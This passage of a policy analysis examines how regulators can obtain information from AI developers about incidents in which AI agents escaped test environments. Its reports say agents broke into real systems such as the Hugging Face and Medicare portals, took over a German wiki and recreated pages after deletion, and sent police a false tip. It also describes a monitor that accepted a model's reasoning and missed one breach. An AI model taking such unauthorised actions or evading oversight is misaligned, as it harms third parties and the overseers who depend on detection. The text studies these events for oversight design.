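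The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for a missing, incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer as for breaking the Act's main rules on models. The official text does not contain the lower maximum of 1% of turnover that *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives for failures to answer. A company that has broken the rules therefore cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing to answer. It may still be tempted to conceal the infringement, since a truthful answer could prove it and the regulator might never discover a false one.

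### The requests of August 2026

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the AI Office's informal talks with developers as "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where those talks are not sufficient.

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. His date fits the press reports better than Mondaq's.

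One set of questions went to developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen explained its purpose in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other set, on copyright, went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions on the subject.

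Sources disagree on the number of companies. Euractiv and Mondaq put the copyright group alone at more than 30, but the Commission spokesman quoted by Borak gave more than 30 as the total. Virkkunen's October figures support the spokesman. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she spoke of about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright.

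AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* notes that the Commission did not at first name the recipients of its information requests. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?* reports that Google was also a recipient.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not asked every provider because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. This saves work but gives up part of the advantage of a formal request, which lets a regulator put the same question to everyone and compare the answers. In May Christoph had suggested sending requests to every company that had signed the Code of Practice, to establish a baseline and find gaps before they became accepted practice. He also noted that the Commission had told companies outside the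 Code to expect more requests and to provide more detail. About ten recipients may cover most developers of the most capable models, but outsiders cannot check this without the full list.

The regulator can also compare answers only if the companies mean the same thing by the terms. In June the AI Office was still consulting experts on how independent and qualified an outside evaluator should be, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) said that the office planned a workshop on the subject for mid-July. Virkkunen said that the Commission had sent guidance on outside evaluation with the August requests. The companies therefore had the same guidance to work from, but a company that had hired its evaluators earlier in the year could not have followed it when choosing them.

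It is less clear how much pressure these requests put on developers. Mätzler gives their title as "Simple request for information", which for AI systems means a request that the company may ignore. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models and obliges the developer to answer. Yet according to Euractiv, the Commission would follow an unanswered request with a second one and could fine the company only if it ignored that too. The Commission may have chosen to give a warning first even though the law does not require one. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November that the leading developers had replied, so the Commission's response to an unanswered request has not yet been tested with them.

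By then eleven weeks had passed, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies, ECO reported. The Office has few people for this work. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, citing the Associated Press, reports that the EU has added 38 more, though it is unclear how many can assess a frontier developer's safety practices. Christoph said the unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators is even smaller.

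### The questions about incidents

The August requests concerned the companies' general practices, so the AI Office still had to ask about the summer's incidents. Foo reported that a Commission official said on 31 July that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally" with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to ECO, the Office asked its specific questions fourteen weeks later, on 6 November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had taken place in Europe, and which models had behaved in this way.

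Two other reports suggest an earlier date. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, published in mid-October, mentions a request to both companies about incidents caused by their agents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also dates the questions to October. Punto Informatico may have confused these questions with the August requests, since it lists the same subjects, or there may have been two rounds of questions about incidents. Virkkunen's description of the November questions as additional ones fits either explanation.

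Virkkunen said the reports had not been enough, both because they gave no overall picture and because the companies themselves, including developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Officials cannot learn from a report on one event, even an accurate one, how many others there were. They can ask the company for the total, but this works only if the company knows it.

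Some lawyers dispute the legal basis for these questions, arguing that the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as replying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If a court rejected this reading, a developer could refuse to answer questions about such models, because Article 91 allows further questions only where the Commission needs the answers to assess compliance with the Act.

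Under the Commission's reading, it would also have weaker grounds for asking about the OpenAI agent that tried and failed to get round an internet block on 8 May than about the Hugging Face breach, because the agent never left its test environment. Bloomberg's sources mention a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would give the Commission a better basis for asking about near misses, since a developer assessing its risks properly would presumably want to know about them.

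In early December Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Proceedings can end in a fine, but not necessarily soon. Christoph recalls that under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission opened its first proceedings within months of the rules taking effect, and none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

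### American powers to ask

American federal law has no equivalent of Article 91 for frontier models, but some general powers to request information are broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order a company to answer specific questions in writing, in a prescribed form, even when it does not suspect the company of breaking the law. When it does suspect a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which a court can enforce. The FTC's inquiry into AI developers, which became public in September 2026, could draw on both powers. The agency is better placed to act on misleading claims about safety than on an agent's behaviour in a test that never affected a customer.

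Members of Congress can question companies too. A senator's letter is not binding, and a company that ignores it mainly risks bad publicity. A committee can subpoena documents or witnesses, and knowingly lying in a committee investigation is a crime. Public hearings also let outsiders judge the answers, unlike the EU's confidential requests. However, members choose their own questions, so the answers from different companies are hard to compare.

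The state laws on frontier AI rely mainly on reports. California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports but gives it no explicit power to question the developers. The state's attorney general enforces the law and has general powers to subpoena information. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several US states were already investigating.

### Asking without a suspicion

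The main argument for requests is that the regulator decides what it receives. It can ask about events that a reporting trigger leaves out, require the same details from every company, and avoid reports it has no use for. The August requests support this only in part. About ten companies received safety questions on the same subjects, but their replies are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the answers were comparable or gave the AI Office new information.

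Critics can reply that a regulator only asks about what it already suspects, and the autumn's events partly support them. The Commission asked about incidents after the companies had briefed it on some and the press had reported others. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, although Virkkunen had told the scientific panel on 9 October that Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations had also lost control of agents. The Commission could have asked every developer of an advanced model the same questions without any further grounds for suspicion. The answers might have shown whether the two companies had more incidents than their competitors or had simply disclosed more.

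Suspicions can also come from people outside the developer or from whistleblowers within it. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has set up a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on a developer's model. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint from such a company can lead to a request under Article 91. A whistleblower would be especially useful when a developer has discovered an incident and decided not to report it, as OpenAI did with the German wiki.

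A broad question requires even less suspicion. An official can ask a developer to list every case in which an agent entered a system without permission, even if the official does not suspect any particular case. In the EU, a company that omits an event from a list requested by the Commission may be fined for the incomplete answer alone.

A company can tell a regulator only about incidents it has found. If the AI Office had asked Anthropic on 24 August for every unauthorised action by its models, an honest answer that month would have left out the visa applications and the false police tip, because the company had not yet discovered them.

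A question from the Office could still have led Anthropic to search sooner. Article 101 covers negligence as well as intent, so a company that answers without searching risks a fine. It is unclear whether a court would expect a developer to search months of logs before replying, and the wording of the request would matter. A company can answer "list the incidents you know of" without searching its logs. If the Office also asks how the company searched, which models the search covered and how far back it went, officials can judge how complete the list is likely to be.

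The official also has to describe what the company should list, and a narrow description, like a narrow trigger, could miss relevant incidents. A question about security incidents might have missed the German wiki, because OpenAI did not consider the wiki's takeover a security incident. The American agencies' definition of a "control incident" would work better, since it is not limited to break-ins. A still broader definition could fill the list with trivial cases, and it would make it harder for the Commission to show that it needed the answers to assess compliance.

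Broad questions are better at finding events that past reports missed than at warning of new ones. The developer's list of incidents goes out of date as soon as an agent causes another, so officials would have to keep asking. If they asked every three months, the developer would in effect have to file periodic reports. Even then, a break-in the day after a filing could go unreported for three months unless the developer had a separate reason to report it.

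## What each side knows and can find out

Economists call it information asymmetry when the developer knows things about an event that the regulator does not. In 2026 this was only part of the problem. A victim or an outside researcher noticed some incidents before the developer admitted them, and nobody knew about others until the developer searched its old logs.

For each incident, it helps to record the dates when the AI system acted (occurrence), when the developer found out (detection), and when the developer told the people affected or an authority (notice).

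| Incident | Occurrence | Detection | Notice | Days to detection | Days from detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use the German wiki | May to 2 July | Weeks before 4 September, perhaps by early July | European Commission by 7 September, exact date not public | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | At most 54 | At least 29 |
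| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 | 9 |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations during tests | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July | 85 to 114 for the earliest | 3 |
| Anthropic model breaks into other systems during a test | January | August | Date not public | About seven months | Unclear |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. In California, where OpenAI is based, the breach happened on 18 June.

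As the Philadelphia case showed, a reporting clock that starts at detection can shorten only the last of these intervals. Better monitoring can shorten the time to detection. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitored models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended internet use. As a result, it had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

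### When the developer knows and the regulator does not

OpenAI agents' takeover of the German wiki is the best-known case of a developer keeping an incident to itself. Reuters revealed it on 4 September in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had learned of the takeover weeks earlier. The officials kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the wiki incident was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on it.

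Some of OpenAI's staff may have known much earlier. The researchers who uncovered the takeover found that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site after the episode. According to Fortune (2026), they also saw evidence that employees had probably learned of the activity and acted to shut the agents down. If so, someone at the company knew by about 2 July, when the activity ended. The executives may still not have known. In the Hugging Face case, too, the leaders handling the July alarm were unaware of warning signs that one team had seen in May. A regulator that asks when "the company" found out may therefore get different honest answers from different people.

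Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face breach on terms set by OpenAI. Fortune reports that the review covered roughly one week and that the investigators had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. The review also left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week. An official who read the review in August would have learned a good deal about the breach but could not have used it to judge what else OpenAI's agents had done.

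The European Commission has not said when it received OpenAI's incident report, so it may have known about the wiki before the public did. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that the Commission's spokesman confirmed receiving the report on 7 September, three days after the Reuters story. The timing makes it more likely that the report followed the story. If the report came first, OpenAI had told its European regulator about the incident but kept it from the public.

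The Medicare case is better documented, because an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. The agent had been researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally.

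OpenAI's email to the Australian government arrived four weeks later, at 2:42 am on 10 September. Staff at Services Australia found it almost 36 hours later, in their daily check of the inbox for public security tips, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Recording only the date OpenAI gave notice would hide this delay, and reporting sooner to the wrong address would not have fixed it.

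On 6 October Kwon appeared before the parliament's joint select committee on AI and apologised. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and because its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. He said the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting. His account suggests that a rule allowing an incomplete first report would have helped, but this is the company's own explanation of its silence.

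### When a victim or an outsider knows first

People outside the company can notice an incident first, but they often see only its effects. The German wiki's moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June, and the agents responded by creating backups. The moderator knew about the takeover months before the public, but there is no sign that he or she told any authority who the agents belonged to. In July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had broken in but not which model the agent ran on.

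In late August, researchers looking for unauthorised AI activity on the open internet found the agents' messages on the wiki. The group included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, EFE reports. About half of the agents had chosen names that suggested a link with OpenAI, and public server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. This was good circumstantial evidence, but only OpenAI could confirm the link.

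Even the dates differ between accounts. EFE reports that the agents were on the German wiki from 11 May. The programmer Simon Willison, in a timeline taken from the researchers' report, lists the 11 May edits under a different wiki and dates the first edits on the German one to 24 May.

After one case became public, more people searched for others. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers found further sites within days, and Reuters reported at least ten more that OpenAI's agents had used. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts six of the affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him. According to The Standard, OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository.

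These discoveries depended on the agents leaving traces in public. A wiki keeps a visible history of its edits, but a break-in at a private company usually leaves traces only that company can see, and many victims don't notice them. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into told Anthropic they had not detected the activity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the Philadelphia police had the false tip all along, but it had been marked as spam and never reached an investigator.

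A regulator that relied on complaints from victims would therefore have learned about the Hugging Face breach and perhaps the wiki, but probably not the others. The true share of unnoticed incidents may be higher, because incidents that neither the victim nor the developer has found are not counted.

Late notice also makes it harder for victims to check the developer's account. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, points out that many organisations keep security logs for only 90 days. The Philadelphia police heard about the tip after 81 days, and Services Australia heard about the breach after 83. (The article gives 84 for Medicare, apparently because it combines an American date with an Australian one.) The article also says Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini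 model had breached three companies in May. Mitiga has a commercial interest in better logging, but the arithmetic is sound. If any of these victims kept logs for only 90 days, the evidence would have been gone or close to deletion by the time the developer came forward.

### When nobody knows until someone searches the logs

OpenAI's disclosure of its role in the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It stopped all such tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

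In each case the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve hidden information. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and it used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

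The incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs. A regulator's inspector who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. To have a good chance of finding such incidents, an inspector would need to search nearly all the runs or know which ones had internet access, and even Anthropic got that wrong at first.

Anthropic's July review used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, but the agents missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. It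 could still have missed less severe cases, like the visa applications and the police tip that Anthropic reported in October.

OpenAI has undertaken a similar search. It covers agent testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Information Age reported that the material amounted to around 50 petabytes and that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the work. By October the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Regulators could not have asked about most of these incidents specifically, because OpenAI itself could not have identified them before the search.

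What a search finds also depends on how the searcher interprets the records. In July Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models believed that they were in a simulation. It later reran the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence, and concluded that they had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards thinking the internet was simulated. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. One type of automated monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

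Anthropic notified the victims within three days and published its account three days after that, so the first interpretation was a result of reporting quickly. Discouraging such early reports would be a mistake, but a regulator that closed its file in July would have recorded the wrong cause and missed one incident.

### Why silence should count as bad news

A regulator that hears nothing from a developer has to decide what the silence means. Economists have studied this problem with models of verifiable disclosure, in which someone has evidence that they can show or withhold but cannot fake. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) showed that under certain conditions everyone discloses, even those with bad news.

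Suppose a developer's safety quality is a number v between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and every value is equally likely. The developer knows v and can prove it, for instance by showing the regulator records of what its agents did in the past three months. It wants the regulator to believe it is as safe as possible. The regulator cannot see v, so if a developer stays silent, the regulator assumes that developer's quality is the average for all developers that would stay silent.

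If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would put each at 0.5. A developer at 0.8 would then gain 0.3 by showing its records, and every other developer above 0.5 would also gain by disclosing. Once they have all disclosed, the silent developers lie between 0 and 0.5, so the regulator puts each at 0.25. Those above 0.25 then do better by disclosing, which lowers the average of the remaining group to 0.125, and so on.

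The process cannot stop partway, because if all developers below some level t stayed silent, the regulator would estimate their level at t/2, and a developer just below t would gain almost t/2 by disclosing. Only the developer at exactly 0 has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. It would make a duty to report unnecessary, since developers would disclose for fear of what the regulator would conclude from their silence.

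The result needs several premises:

- The evidence is verifiable, so a developer cannot claim a higher v than it has.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- The regulator knows that the developer has the evidence.
- The developer wants only to look as safe as possible to the regulator.
- The regulator draws the right conclusion from silence, and the developer expects it to.

The summer's events violated at least the third premise. Before September the public did not know that OpenAI held records of a takeover of a German wiki, and hardly anyone would have taken its silence as evidence of anything. The next two models each relax one premise and keep the rest.

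### When disclosure has a cost

Boyan Jovanovic, in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), and Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), assumed that disclosing also causes a loss. For a developer, the loss might be staff time or the exposure of a trade secret. If the loss is c, measured on the same scale as the regulator's opinion, a developer that discloses now gets v − c.

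Let t again be the level below which developers stay silent. The regulator puts a silent developer at t/2. A developer exactly at t must be indifferent between the two choices, because otherwise the line would lie somewhere else. This gives:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If the cost is 0.1, every developer below 0.2 stays silent, which is a fifth of them. If it is 0.02, only those below 0.04 do. At 0.5 or more, even the safest developer gains nothing from disclosing, so the regulator hears from nobody. The threshold is twice the cost because silence is worth t/2 rather than nothing. The least safe developers benefit from the silence of slightly safer ones that don't find it worthwhile to disclose either.

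The regulator most needs to hear from the developers that stay silent. A voluntary scheme with a long form could receive reports from 80% of developers and still miss the worst fifth. A shorter form would reduce c and bring in some of them, although in this model the very worst stay silent even when c is small.

### When the developer may have nothing to show

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the cost of disclosure and the assumption that the regulator knows the developer has evidence. The developer has evidence with probability p, and the regulator knows only this probability. A developer without evidence cannot prove that it has none. In the case of AI incidents, such a developer might be a company that has not searched its logs.

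A developer with bad evidence can now stay silent and pass for one that has not looked. Suppose that developers with evidence stay silent if their quality is below t. The silent group then consists of a share 1 − p of all developers that have no evidence, with an average quality of 1/2, and a share pt that are hiding evidence, with an average quality of t/2. The regulator's estimate for a silent developer is the weighted average:

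[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer at t must again be indifferent, so this estimate has to equal t. Multiplying out and collecting the terms gives:

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

The positive solution is:

t = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p))

At p = 0.5, the square root is about 0.71, so developers with evidence stay silent below 0.41. At p = 0.9, it is about 0.32, so they stay silent below 0.24.

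| Probability that a developer has evidence (p) | Those with evidence stay silent below | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Suppose a developer with a quality of 0.3 has searched its logs. If the regulator thinks there is an even chance that the developer has searched, it will estimate a silent developer's quality at 0.41, so the developer keeps quiet. If the regulator puts the chance at 0.9, that estimate is only 0.24, and the developer does better to show what it found.

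A disclosure cost and the regulator's uncertainty together keep more developers silent than either does alone. When p is 0.9, a disclosure cost of 0.05 raises the threshold below which developers stay silent from 0.24 to 0.29.

### Asking whether the developer has looked

Proactive reporting does little to raise p. A regulator that waits for reports and receives none cannot tell whether the developer searched and found something, searched and found nothing serious, or never searched. In August the Australian government had no particular reason to think that OpenAI was holding evidence about a Medicare portal, so the company's silence did not hurt its standing with the government. The model doesn't show that this is why OpenAI stayed silent, and Kwon gave other reasons.

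A regulator can address this uncertainty directly by asking about the developer's search as well as the incidents. Once a developer has credibly said that it searched everything, p for that developer is close to 1, and almost any refusal to share the results looks like concealment. Asking about only one incident would leave p unchanged for all the others.

The effect can be large if the regulator has underestimated how much developers know. Suppose 90% of developers have searched their logs but the regulator believes only half have. Developers who have searched and found evidence below 0.41 can then stay silent, and they make up 37% of all developers. If a round of requests corrects the regulator's belief to 90%, the share that hides evidence falls to 22%.

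A higher p helps in a different way when it reflects new searches. The share of all developers that disclose evidence rises from 29% at p = 0.5 to 68% at p = 0.9, so the regulator learns much more. The share that hide evidence barely changes, from about 21% to about 22%, because more developers have evidence to hide.

American politicians have already asked questions of this kind. On 10 August Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, sent Anthropic questions about its three incidents. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that the company had not answered one of them. It asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen anomalous activity before 23 July, including unexpected network traffic, whether network logs existed, and who was responsible for reviewing them. An answer would show whether the companies had the evidence before they looked for it. Casar's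 office also told OpenAI that it had failed to release the logs he had requested and had pointed him to its published reports instead.

At the Australian hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and found none. "We have looked," he said, according to KBC. His answer was far more informative than the absence of a report, which could have meant that Anthropic had not searched. But the committee had no obvious way to check how well Anthropic had searched, and since the company had already missed one incident in its first review, it might have missed others.

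A regulator that only asks developers whether they have searched may give them a reason not to. Before searching, a developer doesn't know its v, which averages 0.5. If it searches and the regulator knows this, it will have to disclose whatever it finds, and it will earn 0.5 on average. If it openly declines to search, the regulator still estimates its v at 0.5, so any cost of searching makes not searching the better choice. OpenAI's bill of half a million dollars a day suggests that this cost can be substantial. The regulator therefore has to require a search or treat the failure to search as a bad sign in itself.

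### What the model leaves out

Unlike the developers in the models, who cannot lie, a real developer can file a false report or omit the worst details from a true one, and the regulator may lack the access to notice. Penalties for misleading answers make lying riskier, but the regulator still needs to verify reports, which for most of these incidents would require the developer's own logs. Unless someone outside the company can inspect the search, a developer can lie about whether it searched for incidents as easily as about what it found.

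The models also treat a developer's evidence as one item, either shown or withheld. A real developer has many incidents and can report only some of them. OpenAI published a long account of the Hugging Face breach in August while keeping quiet about the wiki. A reader who took that account as proof of candour would have been less likely to suspect that OpenAI was withholding another incident. A regulator can counter this by asking for a complete list, as the AI Office in effect did when it asked for the number of incidents in November.

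The models also leave out outsiders, such as researchers, who might expose hidden incidents. Adding them to the model makes developers disclose less if exposure leaves a developer no worse off than disclosure would have. Suppose p is 0.9 and outsiders expose half of the developers that hide evidence. A silent developer that nobody has exposed then looks less suspicious, because one that was hiding evidence might well have been exposed, and the threshold for silence rises from 0.24 to 0.30. The regulator still learns more overall, because the share of all developers with hidden evidence that nobody exposes falls from 22% to 13%. Exposure encourages reporting only if hiding an incident harms the developer beyond the harm from the incident itself. That depends on penalties, which also give developers reasons for silence that these models ignore.

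The developer in these models either knows its true quality or knows nothing. On 30 July, Anthropic had only partial knowledge. It had searched for incidents, disclosed the three it found and urged other developers to do the same, but its search had missed transcripts containing a fourth. Under the models, p was close to 1 and Anthropic had disclosed everything, so a regulator would have had no reason to ask again. Preparing transcripts for an outside reviewer later revealed the fourth incident, from January.

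## How many reports a regulator can handle

A developer that searched all its logs and reported everything it found could still leave a regulator badly informed, because officials have limited time to read. A regulator's load is the number of reports it receives divided by the number it can examine properly. Officials can examine every report if the load is one or less. At a load of ten, they can examine only a tenth, and what they learn depends on how that tenth is chosen.

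Suppose developers' agents cause 1,000 unusual events a month, 10 of them serious, and the regulator has the staff to examine 100. If developers send all 1,000 and officials pick 100 at random, they find one serious event on average, and in about a third of months they find none. If developers instead sort the events first and send only 100, including 8 of the 10 serious ones, officials can examine them all and find those 8. To find 8 on average without this sorting, officials would have to examine 800 events a month, which would take eight times the staff.

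A more cautious filter can produce a worse result. If developers send 300 events, including 9 of the 10 serious ones, the regulator receives more of the serious events but can examine only 100 of the 300. It finds 3 serious events on average, five fewer than with the narrower filter.

The example assumes that officials cannot tell which reports are serious until they examine them. A severity rating on each report would let them start with the worst, and 1,000 well-labelled reports could be almost as useful as 100 filtered ones. But if the developer assigns the ratings, the regulator depends on the developer's judgement just as much as it does with filtered reports.

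### A biased filter and how to check it

A developer can filter out incidents by mistake that it should have reported. For example, a filter built on the monitor that would have missed Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident could drop the same kind of event every month. A developer can also deliberately withhold incidents that would embarrass it.

Suppose developers send 100 of 1,000 events but include only 3 of the 10 serious ones. Officials would still find more serious events than in a random sample of 100, which would contain one on average. But they could use a random sample to estimate the total. If they found one serious event in it, they could estimate, very roughly, that there were 10 among the 1,000. If they found 3 among 100 reports that developers had selected, they could not tell whether developers had held back seven others or none.

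The regulator can check the filter by using, say, 20 of its 100 monthly examinations on a random sample of the 900 events that developers rejected.

| | Good filter (sends 8 of 10) | Biased filter (sends 3 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious events among the 900 rejected | 2 | 7 |
| Chance that one month's sample contains at least one | 4% | 15% |
| Chance that a year's samples contain at least one | 42% | 85% |

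This check is weak. In any one month it would probably miss the bias. After a year it would probably have found a serious event, but that could easily happen with a good filter too, so one such event would be little evidence of bias. The check also takes staff time. With 80 examinations left for the 100 events that developers sent, officials using the good filter would find 6.4 serious events a month instead of 8.

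Officials are much more likely to find withheld serious events if they know where to look. Suppose developers keep a short index of every event, with a field showing whether the agent reached the open internet. If 100 of the 900 rejected events did, and 6 of the 7 withheld serious events are among them, a sample of 20 from those 100 has a 75% chance of including at least one serious event in the first month. Anthropic narrowed its own search similarly by picking out transcripts with signs of internet access. The regulator would receive one line for every event and ask for the full record of only a few. It would still depend on developers to fill in the index honestly, but a false entry is easier to prove than a poor judgement about what was serious.

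### Load sharing between computers

The terms "sender-initiated" and "receiver-initiated" come from research on computer networks, where load is also the central variable. *A Comparison of Receiver-Initiated and Sender-Initiated Adaptive Load Sharing* (Eager, Lazowska and Zahorjan, 1986) studies networks in which every computer receives its own tasks. By chance, some computers have a queue while others are idle, and moving tasks to the idle ones shortens the average wait. No central computer directs the transfers, so busy and idle computers have to find each other.

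Under a typical sender-initiated policy, a computer tries to pass on a new task if its own queue has already reached a set limit. It picks another computer at random and checks the length of that computer's queue. If that queue is below the limit, it sends the task there. Otherwise it tries another computer, and after a fixed number of failures it does the task itself. Under a receiver-initiated policy, when a computer finishes a task and has little or nothing left to do, it checks other computers at random and takes a task from the first that has one waiting.

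Eager and his colleagues found that sender-initiated policies work better when the network's load is light to moderate, and receiver-initiated policies work better at high load, provided that a transfer uses about the same resources under both. The main reason is how easily each side can find a partner. The table gives a simplified calculation that allows three attempts, uses the standard formula for a queue with random arrivals, and ignores the effect of the transfers.

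| Share of time that computers are busy | Chance that a busy computer finds an idle one | Chance that an idle computer finds one with a task waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 58% |
| 70% | 66% | 87% |
| 90% | 27% | 99% |

When computers are busy 90% of the time, most searches by senders fail, and answering them takes time that the busy computers cannot spare. An idle computer looking for work finds it almost at once. But a sender passes on a task that has only just arrived, while a receiver may have to take one that is already running, along with the work done so far. If moving a running task takes too many resources, receivers lose their advantage.

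For AI incidents, the developer is the sender and the regulator is the receiver. While the regulator has time to spare, developers should send reports as events occur, since officials can read them immediately. Once the regulator is overloaded, another report only joins the queue, so it is better for officials to choose the next case when one of them is free. This part of the analogy holds because a regulator, like an idle computer, can detect its own spare capacity, while the sender usually cannot.

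Unlike the computers in this analogy, developers may hide incidents for fear of penalties, so a regulator that asks about incidents cannot count on a true answer. Reporting an incident also adds to a developer's work, whereas passing on a task reduces a computer's.

An idle computer can take any task, so it finds work more easily when every other computer has a queue. High load has the opposite effect on a regulator looking for 10 serious events among 1,000, because more harmless events make the serious ones harder to find. Asking developers for reports helps an overloaded regulator only if it can describe which ones it wants.

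The order in which a regulator reads reports also matters. Dandamudi (1995), in *The Effect of Scheduling Discipline on Sender-Initiated and Receiver-Initiated Adaptive Load Sharing*, points out that most earlier comparisons assumed computers do their tasks in order of arrival. A regulator should instead read urgent reports first, because a report that an agent is still inside a hospital's network loses most of its value if it waits behind a hundred others. The 1986 result therefore supports letting an overloaded regulator choose more of what it examines, as long as developers keep sending urgent warnings.

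### When fear of fines produces too many reports

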